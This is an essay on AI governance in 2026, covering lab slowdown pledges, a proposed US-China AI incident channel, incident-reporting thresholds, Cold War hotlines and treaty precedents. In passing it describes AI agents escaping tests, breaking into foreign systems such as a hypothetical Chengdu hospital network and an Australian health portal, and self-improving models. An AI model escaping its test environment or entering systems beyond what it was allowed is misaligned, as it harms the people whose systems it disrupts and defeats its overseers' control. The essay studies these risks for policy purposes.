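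OpenAI had already slowed down on its own after the July attack, pausing one kind of training and work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight. Altman also said the company would not go public in 2026 because of "everything happening with safety", Zee News' *It can take over the internet* reported. The pause did not last, and by September GPT-6 Astra was setting records on a mathematics benchmark. On 17 November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two top-ranked models came from the companies that had promised the most in September.

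The companies may still have followed their own advice, since Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast. But neither company had stated a speed, a threshold or a date, so outsiders can't tell whether either slowed down. The evaluators could eventually help, if the companies let them publish how long each model spent in testing and whether anyone cut the testing short.

Competition law makes stronger promises harder. Each lab may lawfully slow its own work and say so in public. Labs could rely on one another more if they jointly promised to slow down, set a common limit and checked that everyone kept to it, but that is the kind of agreement a court is most likely to condemn, because it resembles a cartel. A government can avoid the problem by imposing the same limit on every company, and Amodei called regulation the most effective way to set the pace. Until a government does so or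 Congress passes an exemption, lawyers are likely to keep release dates and training limits off the agenda when the Accord's signers meet.

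## What would an incident channel between countries need?

Competition law does not stop governments from warning one another about AI, but rival governments have had even less practice at it than rival labs. At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI risks. An agent that escapes from a test in one country can get into a computer in another within seconds, and officials who find it on a hospital's or power station's computers may mistake it for an attack.

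### What the two governments announced

The White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel with China in three sentences of a fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*. The "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. The two countries also "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

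According to CBS News, a one-page statement from China's Foreign Ministry promised a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents. The Chinese wording in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) uses the ordinary term for artificial intelligence, although the White House had announced that both leaders would use "super intelligence". The phrase "AI-related incidents" could cover both a gang that uses a chatbot for fraud and an agent that breaks out of a test. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, described a narrower channel for each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

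US officials announced plans for an incident line before the presidents met, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The US-China dialogue on AI governance is a few months older. Beijing confirmed it after Trump's visit in May, when both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026).

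Trade officials run the dialogue. Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng chaired the September session, and the two sides used their trade talks to prepare the next one, set for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. This gives the dialogue powerful sponsors but ties it to a tariff truce that faces a deadline in January, so the AI talks could collapse if the trade talks do.

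### What the Shenzhen summit added

On 10 November Bessent said the two countries would use the coming dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen nine days later. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention the alert channel. The United States had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared.

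American officials announced two further results after returning home. Reuters reported that Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it.

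Trump announced the second result on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The two militaries have more experience talking to each other. One working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another on safety at sea met in Shanghai later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But they had not yet finished an accident-prevention memorandum that Beijing had announced in September, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

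### A duty to report at home

China analyst Paul Triolo said in VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and each would probably need technical staff for the job.

The order makes sense because private companies hold most of the evidence about AI incidents. Missiles and warships belong to governments, so Washington and Moscow could promise to warn each other about them without new domestic laws. But an American official can learn about an escaped AI agent only from the developer, a victim or an intelligence agency.

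Neither country meets Triolo's first condition. California's law, the only American frontier law in force in December 2026, covers few events that hurt nobody. Its reports go to a state office, which may pass them to the federal government, the only level of government that deals with Beijing. The federal Super Intelligence Force has demanded immediate disclosure of incidents but set no penalty for failing to disclose them.

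China's four-hour cybersecurity deadline is much shorter, but it is written for operators whose own networks or data suffer damage. A Chinese developer whose agent damages a hospital abroad apparently has no clear duty to report it. Chinese officials have wide powers to demand a company's records, so this gap matters less once they suspect an incident.

Companies voluntarily disclosed several incidents in 2026, and Anthropic told the White House about its visa forms although no law required it to. If the forms had been on a Chinese government website, American officials could have passed the warning on to China. A channel could therefore start before national laws require companies to report incidents, but it would carry only what companies chose to disclose.

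### Judging a report and agreeing on a threshold

Someone has to decide whether a company's report describes a fault in one test or a danger to another country. That takes people who can quickly read an agent's activity records. Triolo suggests using existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre has the skills, but the Force is designing the reporting process. China has several regulators with a claim to the role, and neither government has publicly named the office that would decide.

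The two governments also need to agree on which events to report to each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Several incidents in 2026, including the breach of an Australian government health data portal that Australia attributed to an OpenAI agent, would have met Triolo's trigger if they had happened between the two countries. Probably few or none would have been serious enough to meet Chan's.

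Nuclear regulators avoid having to choose a single trigger. Since 1990 they have rated accidents on a scale from 0 to 7, and countries are expected to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promptly about events at level 2 or above. An AI scale that combined the experts' suggestions might look like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An agent escapes a test but stays in its developer's network | Summary at the next dialogue |
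| An agent enters systems in the other country but disrupts nothing | Notice within 24 hours |
| An agent disrupts a hospital, bank or power grid there | Notice at once, with the line open until the agent stops |
| An agent reaches nuclear command systems | Immediate contact between leaders |

The last row follows Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, who said that news of such an incident should reach both leaders quickly.

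### Staff, a line and rules on secrecy

An incident channel needs staff at each end who can answer at any hour, understand the message and know whom to alert. The United States and the Soviet Union opened nuclear risk reduction centres in 1988, where staff routinely exchanged notices of missile launches and inspections. They used formats agreed in advance, which avoided arguments over translation in a crisis. An AI incident notice could also use a standard format, giving the time, the affected systems, the AI agent's network addresses, what the agent is doing and how to stop it. The OECD's common format for incident reports already covers some of these details.

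The form should leave out anything the other side does not need to defend itself. A hospital trying to remove an agent does not need to know how the developer trained the model or how the model scored on hacking tests. But if the agent got in through an unknown flaw in widely used software, a useful warning may have to identify the flaw, and the receiving government could then exploit that flaw against others. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report such flaws to the government within two days, and Microsoft argued in 2022 that this had probably helped Chinese state hackers. One solution is to tell the software's maker first and send only the network addresses and a recommended defence through the channel until a repair is ready.

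Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. They would also need to decide what a country admits by sending a notice. If a warning could be used as evidence in a compensation claim or as grounds for sanctions, the sender's lawyers would want to approve every word, and the notice might arrive too late to help.

### Accident or attack

Sisson divides AI incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks. The victim may be unable to tell them apart for days. Suppose a Chinese hospital's computers fail, and the failure is traced to an American cloud provider. Chinese officials think there is a 20 per cent chance of an accident and an 80 per cent chance of an attack. They expect Washington to send a notice in 60 per cent of accidents, and to send a notice falsely claiming an accident in 10 per cent of attacks.

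If a notice arrives, the probability of an accident rises to 0.12/0.20, or 60 per cent, and if none arrives, it falls to 0.08/0.80, or 10 per cent. If the officials expect an attacker to send a false notice half the time, a notice raises the probability only to about 23 per cent.

The strongest argument for Triolo's sequence is the case in which no notice arrives. If Washington has heard nothing from the developer, it cannot send a notice, but officials in Beijing who expect one will take the silence as a sign of hostility. The estimate falls from 20 to 10 per cent even though the silence is not evidence of hostility. Opening a channel before domestic reporting works can therefore make a misreading more likely, unless each government tells the other how little it is likely to hear from its own companies.

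A notice is more believable if the sending government also takes actions that an attacker would avoid. For example, it could have the developer stop the agent within minutes and give investigators its activity records. An attacker could fake some records, but stopping the agent would mean giving up the attack.

### A hospital in Chengdu

Suppose that in December 2026 an American developer tests an agent's hacking skills on a misconfigured network. The agent gets into the computers of a hospital in Chengdu and locks its appointment system. Doctors postpone operations, but nobody is injured.

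The hospital must tell Chinese authorities within four hours, or one hour if it counts as critical infrastructure, so Beijing will soon know that something is wrong. The American side is slower. Developers took weeks or months to notice several of the 2026 incidents, and once this developer noticed, California would not require a report because nobody was hurt. The table sets out this case beside its mirror image, a Chinese agent in an American hospital:

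| Step | American agent, Chinese hospital | Chinese agent, American hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Developer notices | Possibly after weeks | Possibly after weeks, or never if someone else runs a downloaded copy |
| Developer must tell its own government | Not under California law | No clear duty for damage abroad |
| Officials judge the report | Federal process still in design in mid-October | No publicly named office |
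| Officials know when to notify the other side | No published threshold | No published threshold |
| Someone sends and receives the notice | No publicly named staff | No publicly named staff |

Notice could stall at the second step in both directions. If the American company volunteered a report, the report could also stall at the fourth step, because officials have no published rule for deciding whether a hospital incident without casualties qualifies. If a patient died, the company would legally have to report it, but California's usual deadline is 15 days. The state also requires the company to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours when there is a threat to life, but the company might take that to mean an American authority.

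Beijing could probably get an answer sooner by asking American officials, who could pass the hospital's network addresses to the main developers and cloud companies and ask them to search their records. Hugging Face and OpenAI traced July's attack in much the same way, by comparing evidence. The channel should therefore carry questions, which require no new reporting law, as well as warnings.

### The hotline, the navies and the nuclear convention

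During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. The following June the two governments agreed on a direct link between Washington and Moscow, which opened in August 1963. The link used teleprinters because written messages gave leaders time to think and translators time to work. Operators kept it ready by exchanging test messages around the clock.

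In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American planes heading that way were only going to help the ship. In 1979 Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, which Carter thought was false. So a hotline can prevent a misunderstanding when one side wants to tell the truth, but it can also be used to lie.

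The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 governed conduct as well as communication. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. The agreement prohibited simulated attacks on the other side's ships, required standard signals, and committed the two navies to regular reviews, where naval officers could go through each incident without diplomats or the press.

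Serious incidents became less common, and the navies kept talking after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had cut many other contacts. The agreement did not end deliberate confrontation, and in 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. It lasted partly because it was narrow and did not require either navy to give up a ship or reveal what its ships could do. An AI equivalent might prohibit both countries' labs from running hacking tests on networks connected to the internet, and have engineers review each year's failures.

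China and the United States have had their own maritime safety agreement since 1998, but it mainly provides for meetings. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach Chinese officials who could speak with authority. The same could happen with an AI channel if the person who answers needs permission to talk.

The closest precedent is the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April that year. The outside world learned of the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station found radioactivity on their clothing and equipment. Governments adopted the convention in September, five months after the accident. If an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter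 for safety, the country must notify states that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA. Each country must also name a contact point that is always available.

The convention makes the reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary, and governments will probably want the same exception for military AI. The convention also doesn't guarantee that countries will be candid. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear complex. Russia denied being the source. The source of an AI incident would be harder to trace, because investigators have no equivalent network of detectors and an AI agent can work through rented computers in a third country.

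The convention also shows the limits of Triolo's condition. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl plant, and officials in Moscow knew about the explosion within hours. They were unwilling to warn other countries, and a domestic reporting law would not have changed that.

### What wider bodies offer

A channel between the United States and China would not help a hospital in Nairobi respond to an AI incident. Several international bodies include more countries, but none runs an emergency line for AI.

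In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a code of conduct under which developers of advanced AI should work towards sharing information about incidents. Since 2025 the OECD has collected and published companies' answers to a questionnaire on how they follow the code. About 20 organisations, none of them Chinese, appeared in the first round. Readers can compare how companies look for and handle failures, but the answers describe general practice and would not serve as warnings of particular events.

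Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, formed an international network of government AI testing institutes in 2024. They have run joint tests and compared results, which prepares them to judge one another's incident reports. They could easily add a list of contacts and a standard notice. Australia and the United States both belong, so the breach of the Australian health portal would have been a natural first case for such a notice. China is not a member, and the network does not require members to notify anyone of incidents.

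In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and benefits, and a global dialogue in which governments discuss them. Both cover only non-military uses. The panel could help countries agree on what counts as a serious incident, which would be a useful first step toward a threshold for reporting. But it has no power to obtain a company's records, and in February 2026 the United States voted against appointing its members.

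### How much will rivals tell each other?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in VOA that September's limited results might be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship would allow. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both have reason to guard what they know.

Trump's statements support McGuire's view. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. After it he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," CBS News reported. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and on returning he told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).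 Days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips.

All of these statements concern speed, technology or regulation, and an incident notice need not affect any of the three. Trump also justified the joint guardrails by saying that AI "may be too super". The economist Cui Fan, quoted in Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. That approach would allow a warning about an agent in a hospital. It would probably be much harder to reconcile with Bessent's plan to share testing methods, since a good test of hacking ability shows what the tester thinks models can do.

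Another obstacle is that the two countries would have different things to report. The leading American companies run their best models on their own computers and keep records of what the agents do. China's best-known developers publish their models' weights for download, so they often have no such records. Bessent complains of "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks, but a channel for accidents would rarely carry reports of those attacks. American officials might send most of the warnings, and members of Congress could portray that as a one-sided confession. The exchange would be more even if the channel also carried questions, because either country could ask one whenever its own systems were attacked.

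The channel also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would always get along while both were in power, according to The Straits Times. Trump has about two years left in office. In 2015, Barack Obama and Xi agreed to a dialogue on cybercrime with its own hotline. After Obama left office, the two governments held one more round under a new name, then let the dialogue lapse.

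## Do small steps lead to a binding agreement or take its place?

A hotline that depends on two leaders can lapse when one leaves office, whereas a treaty binds their successors unless they withdraw. That is why many people who fear severe risks from AI want a treaty eventually. They disagree about whether company promises, transparency laws and hotlines make one more likely. Parts of the US administration and the industry want no treaty and would prefer that companies keep policing themselves.

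All of these views came up during one week of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, which Aguirre (2026) describes in *Statement*. On Monday the 21st, the heads of 22 governments and institutions issued their call for control of frontier models. On Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clem Delangue asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls but thought they were far too slow. He wants every country to license AI companies immediately, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt work on AI that improves itself.

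### The case for building gradually

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky argued for starting with voluntary commitments. He defended the if-then rules in company safety frameworks, under which a company promises to adopt certain safeguards if its models gain a certain dangerous ability. He argued that people who expect the ability next year and people who never expect it can both accept such a rule, because it requires little of companies until the ability appears. By following such rules, companies would learn which tests and safeguards work, and regulators could then write those into law.

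Karnofsky sketched a timetable in which companies would publish commitments over the next year or two, formal standards and outside audits would follow, and governments could regulate from about late 2026. Legislators moved faster than he expected, and California began requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks in January 2026. The standards and auditors that were supposed to come first are still missing. Illinois will require audits from 2028, although there is no recognised standard for conducting them yet.

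Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* uses aviation as its model. Airlines and manufacturers worked out their own practices, which spread, and governments made them compulsory where the industry fell short. In the Carnegie study of November 2026, Ziosi and twelve co-authors, two of them from GovAI, apply similar reasoning to SB 53. Whatever form their own laws take, many governments will want to know that a developer has tested a model before releasing it, and to hear when the model causes serious harm. A treaty would need the same information. If governments negotiate one in a hurry after a disaster, they will probably use whatever definitions and inspectors already exist.

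None of these writers thinks voluntary commitments are enough. Karnofsky helped devise the first safety frameworks and later joined Anthropic, so he had reasons to defend such frameworks. But he wrote that no one should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies racing towards large commercial opportunities. He wanted regulators to be stricter with developers than developers would be with themselves, and thought international coordination would probably be necessary.

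### The case against relying on small steps

Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, objected to safety frameworks weeks after Anthropic published the first one. Both worked for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They mainly argued that the frameworks reverse the burden of proof. A nuclear operator must show that a reactor is safe before starting it, while under a framework a company may keep building until a test shows danger. They added that the tests cannot cover every danger, that nobody knows which safeguards would control a much more capable model, and that a company could drop its rules whenever it judged a competitor reckless.

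They also claimed that a company could write a framework without stating whether it would pause. That was unfair to Anthropic, whose first policy promised to pause. But Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026 because its rivals were pressing ahead, so the objection about competitors has held up well.

An essay published in 2023 by OMFIF, a forum for central banks and investors, argued that voluntary commitments can be helpful but should not "distract us" from binding rules. PauseAI's *Why we need AI Safety Summits* goes further but exaggerates when it claims that companies ignored their earlier pledges. By the end of 2024, outsiders could confirm that companies had kept just over half of their promises to the White House. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes a better point in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He argues that Britain's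 AI Security Institute can't protect the country from a company that refuses testing, because it tests models only when companies agree. Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence on its own soil and then recruit other countries.

These groups have proposed several treaties. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group whose *Summary* (2026) sets out the treaty's fifteen articles. PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty for all UN members. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that governments agree now on when they will stop later.

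| Proposal | What it would stop | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Training above 10^24 operations, except in one joint international project | The multinational body running that project |
| PauseAI | Training general models stronger than GPT-4 until their developers can guarantee safety | An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| MIRI | Training above 10^24 operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence | The United States and China first, with inspectors at monitored data centres |
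| Scholefield, Martin and Barten | Further development, once the risk becomes unacceptable | Government AI safety institutes, which would judge the risk |

MIRI's treaty would limit training to 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the level at which California's law begins, so it would forbid training that California only asks companies to describe. The limit would rule out models the size of GPT-4, which was released in 2023 and was the first to exceed 10^25 operations. To enforce it, governments would move any cluster of more than 16 top-end chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored facilities. They could do this because a few companies control the supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

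MIRI does not expect governments to sign this agreement without earlier steps, and its proposed route begins with small ones. First, the United States and China would jointly promise not to use AI for acts such as attacking critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking chips at home. Next, they would open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. Then they would negotiate limits and jointly test ways to verify them. The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, although neither government has publicly promised to give notice of training runs.

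Gradualists and treaty campaigners disagree more about which small steps to take than about whether to take them. California's law produces documents about how companies manage risk. The early steps MIRI proposes would produce lists of chips and tested methods of inspection. A limit on training would need both, and no existing measure supplies them.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist and that better training methods could weaken it. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, expresses doubt that the world still has the political capacity to stop.

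Waiting for a treaty could delay other action. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported that when the 22 leaders made their call, the German group AlgorithmWatch replied that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on undisturbed. AlgorithmWatch's director, Matthias Spielkamp, wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against computer intrusion, with prison terms for executives and fines in the billions.

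### Self-policing as the end point

Trump said the White House Accord would have "a tremendous self-policing aspect", Homeland Security News Wire reported. At its signing, he praised what he saw as substantial industry self-regulation, according to Business Standard. His administration sees AI mainly as a race with China, and rules that bind only American companies could slow the United States.

Outside the government, supporters of self-regulation base their case on speed and expertise. The Center for Data Innovation's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US* (2023) argued, when the first White House commitments appeared, that voluntary commitments are faster to write and refine than laws. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk* argues that governments should let industries define their own best practices. The strongest version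 of this view is that engineers inside the labs will see a new danger months before any official does and can change their practices within days. For example, a statute passed in 2024 would have included little about agents that break out of test environments.

However, companies can weaken a rule as quickly as they can improve it, and even the Accord's signers acknowledged that lawmakers might one day write its measures into law. Critics quoted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* pointed out that the Accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still set the scope of their own oversight.

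The industry is divided. Amodei signed the Accord two weeks after calling for a law that would impose audits on every American frontier developer. At the G7 summit in the summer of 2026, AI executives offered to share oversight with governments through a common standards body. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer only if governments and civil society join the body and its standards are binding. Otherwise, the supervised companies would write the standards and could cite them whenever a legislature proposed stricter ones.

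### Asking a court to stop

On 12 November 2026, four American non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to stop the companies developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Neither Congress nor a treaty had done this. In the complaint, the non-profits cite the summer's break-ins and the executives' own warnings that AI could end civilisation. They also argue that no industry has "the right to self-regulate" such dangerous products, in a passage quoted by Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

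The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, as the state's own case against OpenAI does. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harm AI causes. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the groups may meet this requirement. They are much less likely to win the order they want. A judge might well find past break-ins unlawful but leave the decision to stop an industry to legislators. An order would also leave Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer free to continue.

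State governments have asked for narrower orders, which courts may find easier to grant. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request is still pending. In October eight states sued the company over harm to users and asked the courts to bar it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Such an order would make oversight compulsory for one company without anyone negotiating a standard for the others.

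### Three treaties that began with small steps

Early measures can prepare governments for a binding agreement, but they can also relieve the pressure to reach one. Suppose a serious incident would give governments a 20 per cent chance of agreeing on binding limits without preparation, and a 50 per cent chance if they already had shared definitions and trained inspectors. If leaders could respond to the incident by pointing to existing pledges, the 50 per cent would fall, but preparation would still help unless it fell below 20. Nobody can measure these chances for AI, but three earlier negotiations show how the two effects have worked in practice.

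| Subject | First step | What it required | Binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Vienna Convention, March 1985 | Cooperation in research and exchange of data | Montreal Protocol, September 1987: rich countries halve their use of the main CFCs in about a decade |
| Armies in Europe | Helsinki Final Act, August 1975 | Three weeks' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops, on a voluntary basis | Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, November 1990: 20,000 tanks for each alliance |
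| Climate | UN framework convention, May 1992 | National emissions reports, and an aim for rich countries to return to 1990 levels | Kyoto Protocol, December 1997: cuts for rich countries only, in force from 2005 |

The Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer set no limits on any chemical, but two and a half years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs. In May 1985, between the two agreements, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. American chemical companies had also begun to expect rules at home. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had sued the Environmental Protection Agency in 1984 for failing to regulate CFCs, and the settlement required the agency to decide on domestic limits by late 1987. The producers didn't want to face those limits while European competitors escaped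 them, so in 1986 their trade association came out in favour of an international agreement. The Protocol also banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join.

The Convention helped by providing a forum and an agreed process, but the ozone hole, the lawsuit and the trade ban did more to turn cooperation into an obligation. Of these, the lawsuit and the trade ban have possible counterparts in AI. A court order against American labs could give them the same interest in binding foreign rivals, and Aguirre's proposal to shut unsafe companies out of national markets would work much like the trade ban.

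The comparison with the Montreal Protocol fails on verification. CFCs collect in the air, so scientists can measure them without anyone's permission. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. A training run leaves no such trace. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs, while a lab that stops at a threshold has nothing comparable to sell in place of its next model. The chemicals stayed the same during the Montreal negotiations, whereas AI keeps changing. AI companies made their first White House commitments in July 2023, and the time since then is already eleven months longer than the ozone negotiators needed.

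**European armies.** Progress was much slower here, but each step was more demanding than the last. In Stockholm in September 1986, the 35 states that had signed at Helsinki lowered the threshold for announcing military exercises to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and lengthened the notice period to six weeks. They also accepted inspections that no state could refuse. In August 1987, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. By 1990, inspectors and armies had several years of practice with the methods the treaty depended on.

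This is the best historical evidence that small steps can lead to a binding agreement, but Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power may explain the outcome instead. The Helsinki measures had been in place for a decade when he took office in 1985, and they had not produced any limit on weapons. In December 1988 he announced large cuts to Soviet forces without waiting for a negotiated agreement. Still, separate talks aimed directly at troop cuts ran from 1973 to 1989 and failed, partly because the two alliances could not agree how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had. A willing leader was necessary, and agreed data and tested inspections let governments act quickly once such a leader was in power.

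Inspectors can count tanks, and satellites can photograph them, but a country could copy a model's weights onto a few disks. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, considers it hard for inspectors to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. Chips would be easier to count, but a count alone doesn't show what they are computing. The fifteen years between Helsinki and the treaty would also be too long to wait for an AI agreement, because developers release stronger models every few months.

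The 1992 climate convention produced almost everything gradualists hope for, including common accounting rules, yearly meetings and a permanent secretariat, but it did not produce lasting limits on emissions. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any deal that exempted developing countries from limits, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. In Paris in December 2015, governments settled for letting each country set its own target. Each country must publish its target and report on it, but breaks no law by missing it. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1992 and 2015. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time.

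The Paris Agreement is uncomfortably similar to company safety frameworks, although California's law is stricter than Paris in one respect, because it requires large developers to follow the plans they publish. A senator who refused a climate deal without China would probably refuse an AI deal without China too. The climate comparison is too pessimistic in another way, because cutting emissions means changing how billions of people travel, heat their homes and grow food, whereas only a handful of companies, mostly in two countries, train frontier models. But climate agreements are easier to verify, since governments can estimate one another's emissions from fuel statistics. Delay is also less harmful for climate, because the damage builds up over decades and a late agreement can still prevent much of it.

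### Signs of progress and signs of substitution

The three cases suggest what to watch. In Europe the threshold for notice fell and inspection became compulsory, while in the climate talks governments moved from binding targets back to voluntary ones. Some of the signs for AI are already visible:

| Sign | A binding agreement is coming closer if | Small steps are taking its place if | Position in early December 2026 |
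|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Laws require them, and a regulator sees the findings | They stay voluntary, and only the company's board sees the findings | Illinois requires them from 2028; the Accord's auditors report to boards |
| Training thresholds | Rival countries adopt the same number and attach limits to it | Countries agree on a number that triggers only paperwork | 10^26 in three American states and South Korea, 10^25 in the EU, none in China's main rules |
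| A competitor's release | Companies keep costly safeguards anyway | Companies cite the rival and loosen them | Anthropic has dropped its pause pledge, and OpenAI may adjust its safeguards |
| The next pledge | It adds a duty that outsiders can check | It repeats an earlier one | Mixed |
| Use in politics | Legislators write the pledge into law | Opponents cite the pledge as a reason to have no law | The Accord leaves codification open, but the White House wants to end state regulation of AI development |

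Audits are the easiest sign of progress to misread, because Illinois's auditors will mostly judge a company against its own framework. Audits will be stronger evidence if regulators set a minimum standard before 2028.

Matching thresholds can mean little, since New York and Illinois largely copied California's. Agreement between the United States and China would mean much more. Hindustan Times reported that the 22 leaders proposed an international institution that would convene governments when a model crosses an agreed capability threshold. They left the thresholds for later negotiation. A published number or test result endorsed by both countries would be a large step beyond that proposal.

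The next major release by a company outside the Accord will test its signers' promises. Suppose a Chinese developer releases a downloadable model in March 2027 that matches the best American ones. By then, the six signers should have auditors and minimum internal standards. If they don't shorten their testing periods and they let their auditors confirm it, their commitments will have survived the kind of pressure that ended Anthropic's pause pledge. If a signer shortens its tests, other companies and governments should expect the remaining promises to last only while they are easy to keep.

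Repeated pledges need the most scepticism. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and leading AI companies promised in Paris on 9 November 2026 to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents. Companies had already made both promises to the White House in 2023. The new declaration brings in more governments, which has some value, but when the Helsinki states returned to their commitments in 1986, they lowered the thresholds and added compulsory inspections. If governments meet again in 2027, they could take a comparable step by naming the office that receives the warnings, setting a deadline for sending them, and publishing how many it has received.
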